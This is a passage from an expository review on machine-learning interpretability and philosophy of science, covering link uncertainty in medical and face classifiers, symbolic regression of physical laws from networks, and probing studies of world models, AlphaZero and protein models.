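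Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-designed methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 networks for each method, all with at least 96 percent accuracy. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected broad similarities between methods.

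On the task with John and Mary, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models used one circuit and Pythia models used another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters instead of one with 2.8 billion. But the method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so it depends on a circuit search, and Méloux and colleagues found that this kind of search has many answers. A few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

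*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by their weights instead of their activity. The method works for networks that multiply weighted sums together instead of using rectifiers. A layer that computes 2x × 3x has different weights from one that computes x × 6x, but both simplify to 6x². The method compares these simplified forms and gives a similarity of 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

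Comparing weights can reveal features that no test image contains. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond on it. Comparing its outputs on ordinary images before and after this training missed the change, while comparing the weights detected it and traced it to the output for 9. The method can also confirm that an extracted part of a network behaves like the original on every possible input, but this guarantee doesn't extend to standard networks with rectifiers. It can't determine which of several correct algorithms a network uses, because it treats networks or parts that compute the same function by different steps as the same.

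## How can a network's classification be tied to the phenomenon it is about?

Even when we know which features a network uses, we need separate evidence that they are related to what it classifies. If a network classifies a mole as malignant because of its uneven border, we still need medical evidence that uneven borders are a sign of cancer. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and considers it a bigger obstacle to learning about a phenomenon than the difficulty of seeing how the network works. Several philosophers disagree, partly because it is hard to match outside evidence to a network without knowing what the network does.

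### Why a model's inner workings may not matter

Schelling's simple model of segregation illustrates Sullivan's point. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore moves if only two are of its kind, but stays if three are. The process continues until no more coins move.

The lesson is the same whether someone moves real coins by hand or writes a program in any language. The order of the moves changes from run to run, and nobody can predict where a particular coin will end up. But the explanation of segregation relies only on the rule and the clusters that form, so tracing one coin's path would add nothing to it.

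Sullivan makes the same point with factorials. A program can find 7! by multiplying 7 by 6!, which it finds by multiplying 6 by 5!, and so on. Or it can keep a running product as it counts up to 7. Both methods give 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't need to know which one the computer uses. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes.

We still need some knowledge of the model. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and clustered boards come out, the model could not explain anything about cities. Sullivan thinks we know enough about deep networks to avoid this problem. Engineers choose the data, the goal and the training procedure, and they test the result on new examples. Attribution maps also give them a rough idea of which parts of an input matter.

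Schelling's model can teach us about real cities only as far as it is linked to them. The coins stand for people, the empty squares for vacant homes, and the 30 percent rule for a preference about neighbours. With this mapping, the model gives a how-possibly explanation, which identifies something that could produce the phenomenon, rather than a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does produce it. If institutional racism caused all real segregation, the checkerboard would work as before but would not explain any actual city. Only evidence about real people's preferences and moves can show whether it does. The model remains useful once we have that evidence, because it shows how mild preferences can have a large effect.

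### Moles, medical records and faces

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. If we can learn more from one than from another, something other than opacity must explain the difference. Each network raises both a how-possibly and a how-actually question:

| Network | Input | How is it possible to... | What actually explains... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Photographs of skin | recognize melanoma from a photograph? | why a particular mole is likely to be cancerous? |
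| Deep Patient | Medical records | predict many diseases with one model? | why certain patients develop a disease? |
| Face classifier | Photographs from dating websites | predict a person's stated sexual orientation from a photograph? | why people differ in sexual orientation? |

Andre Esteva and colleagues published the melanoma classifier in 2017 and reported that it matched or outperformed dermatologists. Its link to the disease is strong because doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to remove tissue for testing. Sullivan concludes that the network, though opaque, can help people understand why a mole should be biopsied. This is how-actually understanding of a diagnosis, but it does not explain why the cancer developed, since a melanoma's appearance is an effect of the disease.

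She also notes that most of the training images showed white skin, so any understanding applies only to that population. In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues, who included members of the original team, reported that the classifier seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers had been more common in the training images of malignant lesions. In 2023 Alex DeGrave and colleagues altered skin images until each of five classifiers changed its answer, then asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers relied on patterns of pigment within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

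These findings weaken Sullivan's best example. Medical knowledge about moles strongly supports predictions based on pigment, which everyone assumed the network was using, but it doesn't support predictions based on a ruler.

In 2016, Riccardo Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients. The network condenses each record into a shorter list of numbers, which a separate classifier uses to predict diseases. They tested it on 78 conditions in 76,214 patients who each had a new diagnosis in 2014 and at least ten records from before that year. Sullivan reports a 15 percent gain in accuracy and particularly impressive results for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict.

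The researchers used medical knowledge to design Deep Patient. They extracted clinically relevant information from the records and left out HIV because infection depends so much on behaviour. But nobody knew why the patterns in the records were associated with later disease. The network also had surprising difficulty predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers attributed this to doctors screening for diabetes at routine check-ups, which means that a record of the test does not distinguish future diabetics from other patients. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She concludes that Deep Patient supports how-possibly explanations and suggests hypotheses, but can't yet explain why anyone becomes ill.

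Denis Agniel and colleagues showed in 2018 how informative such decisions can be. In records from two Boston hospitals, whether a doctor had ordered a test was associated with the patient's survival for 233 of 272 common tests, regardless of the result. This makes Sullivan's suspicion more plausible, but the evidence is about hospital records in general and doesn't show what Deep Patient used.

The face classifier that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018 has the weakest link to the phenomenon it is about, sexual orientation. They used photographs of white Americans whose dating profiles indicated their sexual orientation. With five photographs of each person, the area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. This score measures how well the network ranks people, not what share of the men it labels gay are gay. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 men are gay, and that the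 network flags 80 percent of the gay men and 15 percent of the straight men, which is roughly what a score of 0.91 allows. It would flag 80 gay men and 285 straight men, so only 22 percent of the men it flags would be gay.

Wang and Kosinski took their results as support for the theory that exposure to certain hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. Sullivan objects that many of the features the network tracked, such as grooming and profile-picture conventions, were cultural and unrelated to hormones. The study also treated orientation as two fixed categories and people on dating sites as typical of everyone. Sullivan cites other research that counts against the theory. At most, the network helps explain how someone could predict stated orientation from a dating photograph, and some critics dispute even that.

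Later studies did not settle what the network relied on. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans in 2018 and found that seven yes-or-no questions on topics such as makeup and hair length separated lesbian from straight women about as well as the network did with one photograph. In 2019 John Leuner trained similar networks on new photographs and found that their predictions changed little when a person altered their makeup, glasses or facial hair. However, another of his models did better than chance on faces so blurred that little more than brightness and colour remained. Leuner left open how much of the signal came from the shape of the face and how much from presentation and lifestyle.

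### Must we understand the network as well?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argued in 2022 that this comparison supports only half of Sullivan's argument. It shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because the three networks are equally opaque. Similarly, growing plants in the same light with different amounts of water can't show that plants don't need light.

They also doubted that a network is like a program that calculates factorials. We can ignore how that program works because we know the right answer for any whole number. Nobody has a comparable description of the right answers for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each image is only 28 by 28 pixels and every pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and people have labelled a tiny fraction of them. Schelling's model is also a poor comparison, because he chose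 its rule himself and anyone can reason about what the rule will do.

Another objection is that Deep Patient may show how it is possible to predict schizophrenia, but not how the disease itself could arise. To give a how-possibly explanation of the disease, the network would have to identify a possible cause, as Schelling's model identifies a preference that might cause segregation. This objection seems right. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also concludes that Sullivan overstates the role of such models in providing explanations.

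Räz and Beisbart argued that a how-actually explanation requires some understanding of why the network succeeds. Networks can memorize randomly shuffled labels, yet the same designs trained on the real labels also do well on new images, and researchers could not fully explain why. Without an explanation, they could not rule out that a network's success depended on an accidental correlation that would fail elsewhere. To discover which features the network combines, and how, they would have to learn about the network itself.

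Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, goes further and asks what it would take for a single prediction to come with an explanation. Suppose that a network trained on past weather predicts a thunderstorm. We can write its prediction as an argument:

1. At noon, temperature, air pressure and the other inputs had certain values.
2. The weather develops from those values as the network's function f describes.
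3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm this evening.

Any explanation would have to come from the second premise. On the standard philosophical accounts, that premise would need to contain a law of nature, a cause or mechanism, or a pattern of reasoning that also explains many other things. It might contain one of these, but scientists who have only trained and run the network can't tell. Understanding also requires them to accept the explanation for good reasons and to be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would have happened in drier air. They can't do this with an explanation they can't state.

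Nobody can follow all the calculations in an ordinary weather simulation, just as nobody can follow all those in a deep network. But the simulation's programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so we know it contains part of an explanation. For most networks, we have no similar description in terms of air and water. Beisbart points out that a strong link does not provide one. We could have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains anything that explains them.

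Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, describes how a network that doesn't contain an explanation can still lead scientists to a possible one, which they then support with evidence from elsewhere. Beisbart agrees that networks can be useful in this way, especially if scientists run them many times with different inputs. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "provide understanding" means. Beisbart mainly asks whether a prediction comes with an explanation, while Sullivan asks whether scientists can reach one with the network's help. His argument is convincing on the first question but does little to undermine her answer to the second.

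### Does the network represent the right thing?

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, argue that the term "link uncertainty" is ambiguous. It can refer to an empirical failure of the link, where there is too little evidence that a model's pattern holds in the world, or to a representational failure, where the data and the model misrepresent what scientists want to study.

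A representational failure can occur even when the pattern is real. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Researchers hoped it would identify people who could safely recover at home, and it was more accurate than the other models they tried. But in the data, patients with asthma had a very low risk of death, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The data correctly described the risk under existing treatment, but doctors needed to know the risk without it. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern.

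Shech and Tamir also argue that directly examining a network's hidden layers can improve our understanding of the phenomenon by showing how the network organizes relevant information. Sullivan replies that the amount of detail we need depends on what we want to understand. If a program draws a subway map, the order of the stations matters to a passenger, while the programming language matters only to someone like an engineer who wants to prevent crashes. She agrees with Shech and Tamir that we need to know less about a network's workings if different methods of interpretation pick out the same features. That is reasonable as long as the methods don't share a bias, but several attribution methods share biases, such as a tendency to highlight the main object regardless of what the network has learned.

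Sullivan disagrees more sharply with Shech and Tamir about what a network can help us understand. They propose that it helps us understand the relationships between features in the data, and that we shouldn't expect a causal explanation of why a feature is predictive. Sullivan thinks this focuses too much on the model. Scientists usually study relationships in data to learn about something else, and a network can suggest a causal hypothesis for them to test.

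A further question is whether a network can represent a phenomenon that it does not resemble. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that the word "representation" easily causes confusion. AI researchers use it for a pattern of activity inside a network, whereas here it means a relation between the whole trained network and something outside it. Shech and Tamir give the example of the melanoma classifier, whose input images measured only 299 by 299 pixels. These images resemble real moles less than the original photographs did, which might make the network a worse representation of the disease.

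Sullivan answers in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that scientists don't require other models to resemble their targets. Schelling's checkerboard, for example, looks nothing like a city. On the view she favours, a model represents its target if we can translate facts about the model into true claims about the target. We can learn as much about Barack Obama from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one, provided we know to invert them back.

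The analogy works better for inverted colours than for resized images, because inverting a picture's colours loses nothing, while shrinking it discards fine detail that no translation can restore. That loss matters only if it removes the signs of melanoma, so a lack of resemblance is not a problem in itself.

In Sullivan's translation, an interpretability method first identifies the features that a network relies on, such as differences in pigment, and scientists then connect those features to the disease. She acknowledges that nobody may know the right translation for some networks, and writes, "It might be that this is where ML opacity starts to become an issue". This concession brings her closer to her critics, because identifying those features requires learning something about the network.

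### A reliable link with an unknown mechanism

Jensen argues that the real obstacle is usually something other than link uncertainty. She compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in the evidence without giving its cause. Johann Balmer's formula of 1885 is a good example of such a model. It gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light in nanometres as

λ = 364.5 n² / (n² − 4)

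where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For n = 3, the result is 656, which is the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula matched the measurements, so there was little doubt about its link to hydrogen. But nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Jensen calls this kind of gap mechanism uncertainty, meaning that we don't know which causes lie behind the dependencies a model has found.

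Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks to phenomenological models. They argue that building a network depends very little on the theories of the field it is applied to. This claim fits the melanoma and face classifiers, which used roughly the same method on very different subjects. It fits Deep Patient less well, because the designers used medical knowledge to select the diseases and prepare the records.

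If Deep Patient's predictions hold up in other hospitals, Jensen's term describes it better than Sullivan's does, because we would have good evidence for the pattern without knowing what produces it. In contrast, the mechanism behind the ruler in the skin photographs is easy to guess, since doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them, but the pattern would disappear in a clinic with different habits. Scientists therefore have to deal with both kinds of uncertainty, and reducing one may reduce the other only slightly.

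### Can outside evidence help if nobody knows which feature the network used?

A made-up example shows when outside evidence can help. Suppose that a clinic has photographs of 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles. An uneven border, a dark colour and a ruler each appear with 80 of the melanomas and 20 of the harmless moles. Three networks each use just one of these features, calling a mole malignant if the feature is present. We test all of them in two more clinics, where borders are as informative as before but the other features differ:

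| Test | Accuracy using the border | Accuracy using the colour | Accuracy using the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Clinic with a ruler in every picture | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Clinic with only dark moles and no rulers | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Evidence that uneven borders are a sign of melanoma supports only the network that uses borders, but we can't tell from the original clinic which network that is. Testing in the second clinic lets us identify the network that uses the ruler, and testing in the third lets us identify the one that uses colour. If we had a single network and knew nothing about its inner workings, a score of 80 percent in all three clinics would be good evidence that it does not rely on rulers or colour alone.

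So outside evidence can support a link without anyone inspecting the network, but how strongly depends on the claim. The test results are enough to show that the network's scores predict melanoma in clinics like these, whatever feature it uses. To show that uneven borders explain the scores, the results also have to rule out the alternatives, and we can only test for alternatives we have thought of. The network might be using a fourth feature that happens to accompany uneven borders in all three clinics.

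Ruling out alternatives also teaches us about the network. After the third test, we know more about which feature it uses, although we have never looked at a hidden layer. Räz and Beisbart argue more generally that link uncertainty and ignorance about the network are connected, because reducing one usually reduces the other. Sullivan's position is compatible with this. In her paper on values, she says that the higher-level features a model relies on and the outside support for those features are what matter. She denies only that we need the details below that level.

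Outside evidence can also undermine a link more easily than it can establish one. In the pneumonia case, researchers trained a second model with readable rules on the same data and found the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. They apparently never examined what the network itself had learned about asthma, but they inferred that it had probably learned the same thing and decided not to use the network. This was sensible because the data contained a dangerous pattern and nobody could show that the network had ignored it. But finding only sensible rules in the readable model would have been much weaker evidence that the network was safe, since the network was more accurate and so must have learned something the readable model had not.

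The critics are right that scientists can't explain a phenomenon with a feature they haven't identified. But Sullivan is right that scientists don't always need to inspect the network's internals, since they can often identify the feature by testing the network from outside.

### Evidence that strengthens a link

Testing a network on a new population helps if the population differs in a relevant way. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin classifiers on 656 images of light and dark skin, and all three did worse on dark skin. This kind of test shows where a prediction holds, but not why. Testing Deep Patient would be informative in a hospital where doctors order tests for different reasons, but a hospital with the same habits might reproduce the same error.

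Independent measurements can catch errors that every hospital shares. Suppose 10 percent of patients in each of two groups have diabetes. Doctors test 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and the test is always right. The records will show diabetes in 8 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, so a network trained on them will assign the first group four times the risk. If other hospitals have the same testing habits, its predictions will match their records too. Researchers would discover the mistake by testing everyone. The melanoma classifier has an advantage because a biopsy provides a tissue diagnosis that doesn't depend on the photograph.

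Experiments can test either the network or the phenomenon. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed harmless moles with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin, and found that the ink raised a commercial classifier's melanoma scores. Researchers can learn what a classifier responds to from such an experiment, but nothing new about cancer. To learn about the disease itself, they have to change something in patients' lives or treatment and observe the effect, which is why Sullivan lists clinical trials among the ways to strengthen Deep Patient's link to the diseases it predicts. When a trial would be unethical, such as one that sent pneumonia patients with asthma home untreated, researchers can follow patients over many years or build other statistical models to check the pattern.

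Running a model with altered inputs falls somewhere between the two. Beisbart discusses work by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger, who trained a machine-learning model, though not a deep network, to predict global temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when its input included the effect of human activity on the Earth's energy balance, but not when they left this effect out. This supports the claim that humans have caused at least part of the warming, without anyone having to study the model's inner workings. But the inference is sound only if the model captures the real relationship and the altered input is not a proxy for some other cause missing from the data. Climate scientists can check the second condition because they already know a lot about what warms the planet. The same result would be much harder to interpret in a field with less background knowledge.

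A known mechanism is valuable because it makes a pattern likely to hold outside the data. Melanoma begins in the cells that produce the skin's pigment. When these cells multiply and spread unevenly, they can produce irregular borders and patches of different colours, so a doctor has reason to expect these signs in patients the network has never seen. The hormone theory was supposed to give the face classifier such a mechanism. To establish the theory, researchers would need to measure hormone exposure before birth and show that this exposure affects both the adult face and sexual orientation. They would also need to show that the network's predictions depend on the shape of the face and not on makeup, lighting or how people choose to photograph themselves.

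## Can scientists learn something new about a phenomenon by looking inside a network?

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. The calculation gave astronomers a hypothesis, and the sighting confirmed it. Looking inside a network can also give researchers a new hypothesis, which they may later confirm, but in most cases they only recover something they already knew. This is a sensible way to test a method, because they can check the answer. But it teaches us nothing new about the phenomenon, and a method that works when researchers know what to expect may do worse when they don't.

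### Turning part of a network into an equation

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as division into candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit well, and varies them to make new ones. Longer formulas usually fit better, so the choice has to balance accuracy against length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the highest value of

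score = −Δ log(error) / Δ(complexity)

where each Δ is the change from the next simplest candidate. If two extra symbols cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01, the score is 1.15. If three more cut it only to 0.009, the score is 0.04, so the shorter formula wins.

The search for a formula quickly becomes too large when there are many variables. Suppose the answer requires two formulas, one applied to each of 100 measurements and another applied to the sum of the results, with a billion candidates for each. Searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned the two steps in separate parts, the program can fit a formula to each part separately and consider only two billion candidates.

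Cranmer and colleagues therefore used a graph network, which has separate parts by design. For every pair of particles, one small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network turns the total into an acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the pairwise forces on a body add up to determine its acceleration, although nothing required the messages to be forces.

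To see whether they were, the researchers simulated particles under known forces. In two dimensions, they took the two message components that varied most and calculated how well a weighted sum of the true force components could predict them (R²):

| Simulated force | 100 numbers per message | 2 numbers per message | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
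| Gravity | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a restriction, the messages had almost no simple relationship to the forces. Limiting each message to two numbers worked every time, but someone studying an unknown system may not know how many to allow. The penalty avoids that choice by pushing unneeded numbers towards zero, but it failed for electric charges.

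For gravity in three dimensions, symbolic regression on one message component gave

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes, r is the full distance, and m₂ is the mass of the body doing the pulling. A separation divided by r³ shrinks as 1/r², so this is the inverse-square law. The formula mixes the x and y parts of the force because the second small network can undo the mixing. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not always recover the right law.

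### A new formula for dark matter

The same paper contains a formula that was new. Dark matter, which makes up about 85 percent of all matter, collects in clumps called halos. Using a simulation with 215,854 halos, the researchers trained a graph network to predict δ, a measure of how far the density at a halo exceeds the average. They extracted

δ_i = C₁ + e_i / (C₂ + C₃M_i)
e_i = Σ_j (C₄ + M_j) / (C₅ + (C₆d_ij)^C₇)

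where M is a halo's mass, d_ij is the distance to a neighbouring halo, and the C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882. A formula designed by hand, which simply adds up the mass within a fixed distance, had an error of 0.121. The new formula has seven constants instead of three, so some of the gain may come from its extra flexibility, though overfitting is unlikely with so many halos.

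A stricter test left out the densest 20 percent of halos during training. The method produced the same formula, with new constants. The network fitted the training halos better than the formula did, with an error of 0.063 compared with 0.081. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

The formula passed a demanding test within the simulation, but it is still a hypothesis about the universe, because simulated halos can't show how well it describes real ones. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby and heavier neighbours should matter more, but they left other parts of the formula for later study.

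### How much physics went into rediscovering Newton's law?

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 31 bodies in the solar system, using their positions every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. The network did not receive their masses. Each body had one adjustable number instead, with the Sun's fixed at 1, and training set the other 30 numbers along with the weights. But the researchers built in a lot of other physics:

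- To get a body's acceleration, the network divides the total force on it by the body's number, as in Newton's second law.
- It computes one force for each pair of bodies and gives the second body the exact opposite, as in Newton's third law.
- Forces depend on relative positions and add up.
- Random rotations of the data during training encourage the network to treat all directions alike.

To find how the force depends on distance and mass, the program then tested more than a hundred million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The formula with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation, which also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did.

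The learned masses were wrong by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The error was largest for bodies that barely affect any others, as physics predicts. A planet of mass m feels a force GMm/r² from a star of mass M, so its acceleration is GM/r², and m cancels out. Because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, it has to be inferred from the planet's pull on other bodies, such as moons, which Venus lacks.

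Lemos and colleagues say that the rediscovery was possible only with these built-in assumptions. They describe the data as real observations, but NASA's HORIZONS service calculates such positions from a gravitational model that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data therefore already reflected the law. The study is good evidence that the method can recover a force law when researchers know the general form of the mechanics, but much weaker evidence that it could also find the mechanics.

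### Does an accurate predictor contain the law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a network without these built-in laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights and biases on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The transformer predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force.

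The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to output the gravitational force on each planet, and the results were poor. They also fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its answers for five different samples. Each sample gave a different formula, including

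F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first of these equations doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure gave Newton's law every time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so these strange equations are probably not laws stored in the network. But they show that the network's estimates of force followed no single simple law.

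Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test of a network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. One version uses an agent that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and see how it labels others. They do this 100 times with different labels. A network that thinks of sequences in terms of position should always give R and RLR the same label, and should often give R and RR different ones. There are two scores:

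respecting state = P(same label | same position)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions)

The scores are rescaled so that 0 means the network's answers are uninformative and 1 means they are perfect. A transformer trained to predict the next move scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top choice of move was always legal. On the board game Othello, another transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so learning to predict moves had not improved the network's grasp of the board. Many different boards allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. This is enough to predict legal moves but not to answer other questions about the board.

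For the orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar outputs for very different orbits and different outputs for similar ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa stresses that the study tested only whether models had moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could.

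### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector. The network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned the arrangement of the bins only roughly. A linear probe of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Inaccurate coordinates make it hard to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

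Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could use, and probed for two kinds of quantity:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

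In Newtonian mechanics, two positions and the acceleration a are enough to predict the next position over a short time step:

x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_before + a(Δt)²

If a planet moves from 10.0 to 9.8 along one axis in one time step, it will reach 9.6 in the next step if no force acts on it, or 9.5 if gravity contributes −0.1. A network given only two positions has to compute gravity's contribution from where the planet is, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

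The networks given more positions also made better forecasts, so choosing a network by accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description over Newton's. The study shows that a small change in design can decide which description a network learns, but Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They also made the problem easier by using simulated stars that all pulled equally strongly. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied up to tenfold. Two positions aren't enough to work out that mass, so a network limited to two could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

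### Can fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the use of fine-tuning. They repeated the orbital experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's activity without changing the network. In 50 sets of new conditions, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A linear probe of the raw input reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. After they fine-tuned the network, the correlation was 0.05, and speed and distance had also become harder to read from its activity.

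Fine-tuning can also make a poor network look good. One network predicted the gas in a supernova simulation badly, and a probe's estimates of the energy were off by about 140 percent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses fine-tuning to find out what a network already encodes, but I don't think it overturns the 2025 result. Internò and colleagues point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which could have led the network to discard useful information. That is true of the experiment on our own solar system, but the five odd formulas came from a network fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems with different stars. Also, Vafa and colleagues were studying what a network relies on when it learns a new task, so changes during learning are part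 of what they wanted to measure. And as with any probe, reading the force from the network doesn't show that the network uses it.

The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe also only partly matches Newton's law. It has the form F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r², where P is a leftover expression. Doubling the star's mass doubles the whole force in Newton's law, but it leaves the 1/r² term in this formula unchanged.

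They had more success with gases. For one simulation, they recovered an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, where the correct figure is 1.5. For a red supergiant star, they found

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. They interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas and note that it has the right units. But many wrong terms would have the right units too, and the probe's target was internal energy, which doesn't include the energy of bulk motion. The term may simply stand in for something else that varies with speed. At most, it is a hypothesis about what the network tracks.

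*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) added known physics to the training instead of trying to extract physics from the network. The study trained planetary transformers to estimate physical quantities as well as the next position. Learning to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts even though the forecasts did not use the estimate. However, more accurate estimates of a physical quantity did not always mean better long-range forecasts. This is another reason not to treat a successful readout as proof that the network uses a law to predict.

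### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess offers a more direct test, because people can try to use the ideas researchers extract from a network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so the concepts it learned need not match those people use.

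The concept vectors described earlier start from examples that a person has chosen, such as pictures of stripes. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's own decisions. They compared the line of play it preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for a direction v in its activity such that

v · h⁺ > v · h⁻

where h⁺ is the activation vector for a position in the preferred line and h⁻ is the vector for the matching position in a weaker one. They also required most entries of v to be zero, which makes the concept simpler.

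Many directions can meet this condition, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from some example positions and then choose better moves in others. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and discarded concepts that the human games accounted for well.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions on their own, saw AlphaZero's preferred play, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice.

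The study measured success by agreement with AlphaZero's choices, so it shows that strong players can learn to choose more as AlphaZero does in selected positions, not that they win more games. It still goes beyond rediscovery, because the researchers proposed ideas that seemed to be missing from human play and found early evidence that people could learn them. They also had an advantage that biologists lack, because AlphaZero trained on the complete rules of chess, which left little doubt that its knowledge was about the real game.

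### Protein features and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Biological models have no such guarantee, so researchers have to check their features against other evidence. In InterPLM, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou did this for ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activity and compared the dictionary entries with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what is known about proteins.

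In the best layers, up to 2,548 dictionary entries matched annotations, covering up to 143 biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. At most 46 of the network's original units per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. This is strong evidence that ESM-2 encodes a lot of known biology and that dictionary entries make it easier to find. The study clearly recovered known structure, because it measured success by agreement with experts' annotations.

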